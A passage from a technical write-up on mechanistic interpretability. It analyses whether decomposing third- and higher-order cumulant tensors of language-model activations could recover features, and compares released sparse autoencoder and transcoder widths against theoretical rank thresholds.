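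$$0.008\,\big(a_1^{\otimes3}+a_2^{\otimes3}+a_3^{\otimes3}\big)+0.002\,(a_1+a_2+a_3)^{\otimes3} .$$

Expanding the last power gives cross terms such as $0.002\,a_1\otimes a_2\otimes a_3$.

If the three directions are linearly independent, no three powers add up to this tensor. Four powers do, but infinitely many sets of four vectors fit equally well, because a symmetric tensor in the three-dimensional space that the directions span has 10 distinct entries while four vectors have 12 coordinates. If the directions are perpendicular, the cubic polynomial equals 0.010 at each feature but 0.015 in the direction of their sum, so an algorithm that searches for the highest peak would find that direction before any single feature.

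Some features have to be dependent because of what they represent. For example, every word that starts with "ab" also starts with "a". If a network uses $a_1$ to represent a first letter "a" and adds $a_2$ when the next letter is "b", then $a_2$ never appears without $a_1$. The tensor contains powers of $a_1$ and $a_1+a_2$, so a decomposition returns the sum instead of $a_2$.

SAEs can make a similar mistake. In a toy experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), one of five features was correlated with the other four. When the SAE could use fewer latents at a time than there were active features, the latents for the other four also picked up part of the correlated feature, with the same sign as the correlation. The paper describes negative correlations as prevalent throughout language. Negative correlations between rare features matter less in a cumulant. If two features are each active on 1%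 of tokens but never together, their cross terms are about $-0.0001$, compared with 0.0097 for their own powers.

Ribot and colleagues proved that generic components remain identifiable under a weaker assumption than independence. The strengths need only be pairwise mean independent, meaning that knowing one does not change the average of another. But the theorem also requires $r=d$, and features that tend to occur together violate even pairwise mean independence.

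### Unequal weights

The most extreme inequality comes from massive activations, unusually large values that many language models produce at a few token positions. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied, 70–99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has $d=4096$, that direction accounts for 97% of the variance, mostly because of the first token in each text. Suppose first tokens make up 1% of the data, and an ordinary token has 100 equally strong features, each active on 1% of tokens. The first-token vector is then about 56 times as long as an ordinary activation, and its weight in the third cumulant is over 100 million times that of an ordinary feature. In Llama, leaving out the first token reduces the direction's share of the variance to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%, so a researcher would have to project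 the direction out, as Delisle and Tan do before training their corrected SAEs.

Ordinary features also differ widely in frequency, and therefore in third-order weight. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) ranks the latents of two SAEs for Gemma 2 models by frequency. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, frequency falls roughly as $\text{rank}^{-0.74}$ in one SAE and $\text{rank}^{-0.57}$ in the other. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (Ayonrinde, 2024) finds that frequency is roughly proportional to $1/(\text{rank}+6.8)$ in SAEs trained on GPT-2.

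| SAE | Frequency at rank 100 divided by frequency at rank 10,000 | Extra tokens needed for the rarer latent | Ratio of weights after lifting to order six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, about 16,000 latents | 30 | 900 times | $8\times10^5$ |
| Gemma 2, about 32,000 latents | 14 | 190 times | $4\times10^4$ |
| GPT-2 | 94 | 8,800 times | $8\times10^7$ |

The third column gives the square of the frequency ratio, as in the earlier sample estimates, and the last column gives its fourth power, as in Ding and colleagues' algorithm. For comparison, Anandkumar and colleagues' theorem on power iteration allows weights to differ by only about a factor of 2, times a constant, for 10,000 components at GPT-2's width of 768.

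The table leaves out the most and least frequent latents, and it doesn't account for differences in strength. These matter more than differences in frequency because a latent's third-order weight grows with the cube of its strength. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports an extreme case in which about 2.5% of an SAE's latents accounted for nearly all of its total activation.

An algorithm that looks for peaks in the third cumulant would therefore tend to find strong, frequent features first. With the toy strengths of Elhage and colleagues, the weight $p(1-p)^2/4$ is largest for a feature active on a third of inputs. SAEs seem to behave similarly. In Michaud and colleagues' model, an SAE learns one-dimensional features in order of frequency, which agrees with earlier observations on real SAEs. The first features a tensor method finds might therefore be mostly ones that SAEs already find.

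### Directions that are not random

If tens of thousands of directions were chosen at random in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, a typical direction would have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with its nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues found substantially higher nearest-neighbour similarities for SAE latents in this model, although few were close to 1. Similar directions tend to have related meanings. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes a group of 36 neighbouring latents that respond to wars, pandemics, natural disasters and other harmful events.

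Even moderate similarity between latents can lead a peak-finding algorithm to their average direction instead of to any one of them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a median cosine of 0.144 between 22 latents for words that begin with "a" or with "a" and a particular second letter, in a dictionary of 32,768 latents. If all pairs had this similarity and all weights were 1, the cubic polynomial would be about 1.7 at the average direction but only 1.06 at each latent. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the median cosine fell to 0.008, and the same calculation gives 0.27 at the average direction. The measured geometry therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the network.

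Some groups of similar latents also lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped similar latents and counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of each group's variance. The median group had 2.18 latents per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. If the median group lay exactly in that many dimensions, it would violate the Lovitz–Petrov condition, which allows fewer than 1.5 latents per dimension. The remaining 20% of the variance may be enough to satisfy the condition, but noise in the tensor could hide that variance.

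Regularly spaced feature directions can cancel completely in a tensor. Michaud and colleagues cite evidence that some language-model features have more than one dimension. In a well-known example, the days of the week lie in order on a circle. If seven unit directions were equally spaced on a circle and had equal weights, their third powers would sum to zero. Their fourth powers would reveal the plane of the circle but not the seven positions. The $k$-th powers produce waves around the circle with frequencies up to $k$, and seven equally spaced copies cancel every frequency that is not a multiple of seven, so the positions first appear in the seventh-order tensor. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (2026) studies equally spaced directions of this kind and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. The real days of the week are not equally frequent or perfectly spaced, so the cancellation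 would be incomplete.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that latents active on many tokens tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. If two such latents have equal weights, their third powers cancel because $(-a)^{\otimes3}=-a^{\otimes3}$, while their fourth powers add up to a single component.

But structure can also make a problem easier than a random one of the same size. Suppose that 1,048,576 features in 4,096 dimensions are divided equally among 1,024 topics, that each token has a single topic, and that a shared direction makes the topic easy to recognize. A researcher can then compute a separate moment tensor for each topic. Each tensor has only 1,024 components, so simultaneous diagonalization can recover them if they are linearly independent. This example is simplified, since real features often belong to several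 topics. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) shows that correlations can also help neural networks, which learn faster from higher-order cumulants when the hidden variables behind cumulants of different orders are correlated.

### Variance that sparse dictionaries miss

If activations were exact sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, a good enough SAE could rebuild them almost perfectly. With 64 active latents per token, Delisle and Tan's standard SAEs left 12–33% of the variance outside the first principal component unexplained. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, the usual score, but missed 33% of the variance outside that component. Removing the component before training reduced this error by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models.

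The unexplained part may come from limits of the SAE rather than from noise or a failure of the linear model. An SAE may have too few latents for rare features, or a token may have more than 64 active features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on text from one domain explained about 15–20% more variance than general-purpose ones, which suggests that limited dictionaries cause part of the error. Delisle and Tan also cite work by Joshua Engels and others in which much of the error was linearly predictable from the activation, so it cannot all be independent noise.

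If the unexplained part of the activations were independent Gaussian noise, it would only add sampling error to a cumulant tensor. In the earlier fourth-order estimate, the number of tokens needed grows as the fourth power of the activation's squared length. If 12–33% of the variance were such noise, spread evenly over all directions, a researcher would therefore need about 1.7 to 5 times as many tokens as without it. If the unexplained part were instead missing features or nonlinear structure, it would add terms to the tensor that more data would not remove.

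### Independent component analysis on language models

Among established methods, independent component analysis (ICA) is the closest to recovering features from cumulants, and researchers have applied it to language models. The usual algorithm, FastICA, first rescales the data so that the covariance is the identity. It then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. The rotated $d$-dimensional space has only $d$ axes, so this method finds at most $d$ components.

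*Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) applied ICA to word vectors. The components were mostly semantic, nearly on-or-off, and meaningful in only one direction. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) applied ICA to activations from Llama 3 70B. One-sided components are encouraging for third-order methods because their strengths are usually skewed and so have a nonzero third cumulant.

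Barez and colleagues note that early work applying ICA to network activations found no gain in interpretability over SAEs. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, attribute this partly to implementations that often fail to converge. They used one million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. They first tried to fit $d$ components (768 for GPT-2 Small and 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B) and halved the number whenever the fit failed. Dividing each activation by its length and using a looser stopping rule raised the number of GPT-2 layers where the fit succeeded from 2 to 10 out of 12. However, this division makes each feature's contribution depend on the other active features, so the linear model with independent strengths no longer holds exactly.

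Activations looked almost Gaussian when projected onto random directions, less Gaussian when projected onto SAE directions, and least Gaussian when projected onto ICA directions. Annotators could give at least a tentative label to 142 of 150 randomly chosen ICA components, and had high confidence in 127 of the labels. Activations therefore contain interpretable information that their covariance doesn't capture, even though it is doubtful that the components are independent.

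Rescaling also changes which features stand out. If a component with variance 1 is either on, with probability $p$, or off, its fourth cumulant is about $1/p$, so rare features have larger weights than common ones. The component that Liu and Han labelled "after" had a fourth cumulant of 298, which matches an on-or-off feature active on about 0.3% of tokens. However, when there are more features than dimensions, no rescaling can make them all perpendicular with variance 1.

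*Unsupervised Learning of Word-Sequence Representations from Scratch via Convolutional Tensor Decomposition* (2016), an early attempt to use a cumulant tensor on text, decomposes the third cumulant to learn representations of word sequences. Nobody appears to have published a decomposition of a language model's activation cumulants into more than $d$ components.

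## How do sparse autoencoder dictionaries compare with the rank thresholds?

Several released SAEs have far more latents than $d^{3/2}$. The widest dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a model with $d=2304$, has 1,048,576 latents, while $d^{3/2}$ is 110,592. These widths are consistent with the evidence for a computational limit near $d^{3/2}$, because that evidence is about decomposing a third-order tensor, which SAEs don't do, and because an SAE can have many more latents than the network has features.

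### Released dictionaries

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but million-latent SAEs at only three layers of each model. *Llama Scope* and *Qwen-Scope* (2026) also cover every layer of their models. The table below also includes transcoders, which take the input of an MLP block (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) and predict the block's output from a few active latents. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each for Qwen3 models.

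| Model | $d$ | Type | Widths | Largest width / $d$ | / $2d$ | / $d^{3/2}$ | / $(d^2/6)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | SAE | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 455 | 228 | 9.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | SAE | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 293 | 146 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | transcoder | 163,840 | 80 | 40 | 1.8 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | SAE | 32,768 and 131,072 | 64 | 32 | 1.4 | 0.19 |
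| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | transcoder | 163,840 | 40 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.059 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | SAE and transcoder | 32,768 and 131,072 | 32 | 16 | 0.50 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | SAE | 32,768 | 16 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | SAE | 65,536 | 16 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | SAE | 81,920 | 16 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.019 |

The widest dictionary in each row has at least eight times as many latents as $2d$, the limit of the known algorithms for generic components. To exceed $d^{3/2}$, a dictionary needs more than $\sqrt d$ latents per dimension, which is about 28 for GPT-2 Small ($d=768$, $d^{3/2}\approx21{,}283$) and 64 for Qwen3-8B ($d=4096$). Because the threshold grows with $d$, the same transcoder width is above it for Qwen3-1.7B but below it for Qwen3-8B.

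Only the million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B is also wider than $d^2/6$. A third-order tensor in 2,304 dimensions cannot determine that many components, even with unlimited computing time.

For other models, we can calculate how small $d$ would have to be for the widest dictionary to exceed each threshold. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs with up to about a million latents for five sizes of Gemma 3. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an SAE with 16 million latents for GPT-4. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of 1, 4 and 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed $d$ for GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet.

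| Model | Largest width | Exceeds $d^{3/2}$ if $d$ is below | Exceeds $d^2/6$ if $d$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 1 million | 10,300 | 2,500 |
| GPT-4 ($d$ undisclosed) | 16 million | 64,000 | 9,800 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet ($d$ undisclosed) | 34 million | 105,000 | 14,300 |

The widest dictionaries for all these models almost certainly exceed $d^{3/2}$. Qwen3.5-27B, which is as large as the largest Gemma 3 model, has $d=5120$, and even GPT-3 has only $d=12{,}288$. If Claude 3 Sonnet had the same width as GPT-3, its largest dictionary would be about 25 times $d^{3/2}$ and 1.4 times $d^2/6$.

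McDougall and colleagues also released crosscoders with up to a million latents, which reconstruct the activations of four layers together. These activations form a vector of length $4d$, so the threshold is $(4d)^{3/2}$, eight times the threshold for one layer.

### SAEs learn from individual activations

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

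The encoder computes the strength of each latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation, using the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ as the learned directions. Lieberum and colleagues trained their SAEs to minimize the average over activations of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\cdot(\text{number of active latents}),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the loss favours using few latents.

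Without $\sigma$ and the sparsity penalty, $\hat x$ would be a linear function of $x$, and the average squared error would depend only on the mean and covariance of the activations, which do not determine the feature directions. With $\sigma$, the error depends on which latents are active for each activation vector, so the average loss depends on the full distribution of activations, including information that the third-order tensor lacks. Earlier results in dictionary learning show that such information can make it possible to recover more than $d^{3/2}$ features when few enough are active.

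SAE training has no comparable guarantee that the learned directions are the true ones. An SAE with a million latents returns a million directions for any data, including pure Gaussian noise.

Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Korznikov and others on SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so good scores don't prove that an SAE has recovered the true features.

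Lieberum and colleagues trained their million-latent SAEs on 16 billion tokens, about 1/37 of the 590 billion estimated earlier for recovering as many components from a fourth-order tensor at $d=4096$. But that estimate was for recovering every component, and nobody knows how many of the million SAE directions match features of the network.

Tensor methods could fail even if an SAE dictionary has fewer than $d^{3/2}$ latents. The widest *Llama Scope* dictionaries have 131,072 latents, half of $d^{3/2}$ at $d=4096$. But the moment tensor of the same activations would also contain features that the SAE missed, and these could push the total above the threshold.

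### Why width does not count features

Researchers choose an SAE's width before training, and memory and computation limit their choice. A million-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B has about 4.8 billion weights, nearly twice as many as the model itself. Training the whole *Gemma Scope* release took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

A wide SAE can use its extra latents for combinations of features. Suppose each input shows one of 100 colours and one of 100 shapes, and a network represents these 200 properties as perpendicular unit vectors in 200 dimensions. Every activation is then the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, so an SAE with 200 latents can reconstruct it exactly with two active latents.

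An SAE with 10,000 latents can instead use one for each pair of a colour and a shape. Its encoder gives a strength of $\sqrt2$ to the correct pair and at most $1/\sqrt2$ to any other, so a cut-off of 1 leaves only one latent active. The reconstruction is still exact, but the penalty falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$, so training favours the pairs. The number of latents then exceeds both $d^{3/2}\approx2{,}828$ and $d^2/6\approx6{,}667$, although there are only as many features as dimensions.

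Researchers have observed such combinations in toy models, and Lieberum and colleagues find it plausible that the sparsity penalty encourages them in wide SAEs. They also describe feature splitting, in which one latent in a narrow SAE seems to correspond to several more specialized latents in a wider one.

Wider SAEs can also find new features. *Llama Scope* concludes this from the geometry of its latents, and Lieberum and colleagues note that narrower SAEs completely miss some features that wider ones capture. An SAE can therefore have more or fewer latents than there are features.

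We cannot tell from activation frequencies whether the additional latents in a wider SAE are rare features or fragments of common ones. As Lieberum and colleagues increased the width of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B from 16,384 to 524,288, most latents became active less often. But about 50 latents were active per token at each width, so the average frequency had to fall from about 0.3% to 0.01% in either case.

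In feature absorption, a latent for a general property is inactive on some inputs that have the property because a more specific latent represents it there. The specific latent's direction then includes the general feature's direction, like the sum of directions in the earlier example of words that start with "a" and "ab".

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by learning several nested dictionaries at once. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes one in a comparison on Gemma 2 2B, where it had to reconstruct the activations from its first 4,096 latents alone, from its first 16,384, and from the full set. The smaller sets tend to capture broad properties and the larger ones more specific concepts (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). A single SAE can thus describe the same activations at several levels of detail, each with a different number of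 latents.

Some latents are dead, meaning they are never active. Many of the 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet are dead, but if $d$ were 12,288, even a tenth of the 34 million would exceed $d^{3/2}$. Dead latents are less common in other large dictionaries. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports very few with its training method, and *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number in almost all of its SAEs.

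Training runs with different random seeds also find partly different latents, as in experiments by Delisle and Tan. This could happen whether a dictionary has too few latents or too many. If each run found a random half of the true features, about half of its latents would match those of another run, and there would be twice as many features as latents. If the unmatched latents were instead arbitrary combinations or fragments of features, there could be far fewer features than latents.

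The number of latents in a transcoder is even harder to interpret. According to the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, many latents correspond to individual neurons in the network and are not evidence that it has more features than neurons.

### The constants in the lower bound

Even if an SAE's width did equal the number of features, we would not know where the computational limit lies for one particular $d$. Wein gives explicit constants for the low-degree lower bound. Let the heaviest component of a third-order tensor have weight 1 and the lightest have weight $\lambda_{\min}$. The theorem applies to polynomials of degree $D$ when

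$$r\ \ge\ \frac{513\,D^7}{\lambda_{\min}^2}\,d^{3/2}.$$

Under this condition, the mean squared error in estimating an entry of the heaviest component is at least $1-1/\sqrt d$ times that of a constant guess. At $d=4096$ this factor is 98.4%.

With equal weights, $\lambda_{\min}=1$, and the bound gives the following values.

| Degree $D$ | Smallest $r$ covered at $d=4096$ | Smallest $d$ at which the bound is below $d^2/6$ |
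|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.3\times10^8$ | 9.5 million |
| 2 | $1.7\times10^{10}$ | $1.6\times10^{11}$ |
| 8 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | $4.2\times10^{19}$ |

A third-order tensor at $d=4096$ determines at most about 2.8 million components, so at this width the theorem covers only ranks at which the components are not identifiable. The last row uses degree 8 because polynomials of degree about $\log d$ succeed below the limit, and $\log 4096$ is close to 8. Unequal weights raise the bound further. If the lightest component has a hundredth of the weight of the heaviest, every value of $r$ in the table is 10,000 times as large.

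However, polynomials may fail at much lower ranks than those in the table. For degree one and equal weights, we can calculate the error exactly. The only tensor entries correlated with the first coordinate of $a_1$ are those equal to the sum of the first coordinates of all $r$ components. Since $a_1$ accounts for only $1/r$ of this sum's variance, the best linear estimate has an error of $1-1/r$ times that of a constant guess. The error therefore reaches the theorem's 98.4% at $r=64$, while the theorem requires 134 million components.

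For higher degrees, the exact calculation involves inverting a matrix for which Wein found no tractable formula. The proof instead uses a simpler upper bound on how well polynomials can do, which makes the constants larger.

The theorem that polynomials succeed below $d^{3/2}$ is also uninformative at this width. It requires

$$r\ \le\ \frac{d^{3/2}}{2\cdot3^{3/2}\,D^{81}},$$

where $D$ must be at least $3\log d$. At $d=4096$ this means $D\ge25$, and the right side is about $10^{-109}$, so the theorem does not cover even a single component.

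Both theorems describe how the achievable rank grows with $d$ only up to a constant factor. The widest dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has 9.5 times $d^{3/2}$ features, so a constant of 10 would put it below the threshold.

Testing a claim about how the number of features grows with $d$ would require a series of models with increasing $d$ and a way to count the features in each. Released dictionaries do not provide this. *Qwen-Scope* uses 16 latents per dimension for all its dense models, which use all their weights for every token. As $d$ rises from 2,048 to 5,120, the dictionary width therefore falls from 0.35 to 0.22 times $d^{3/2}$. This trend comes from the Qwen Team's choice of width and would be the same however many features the models had.
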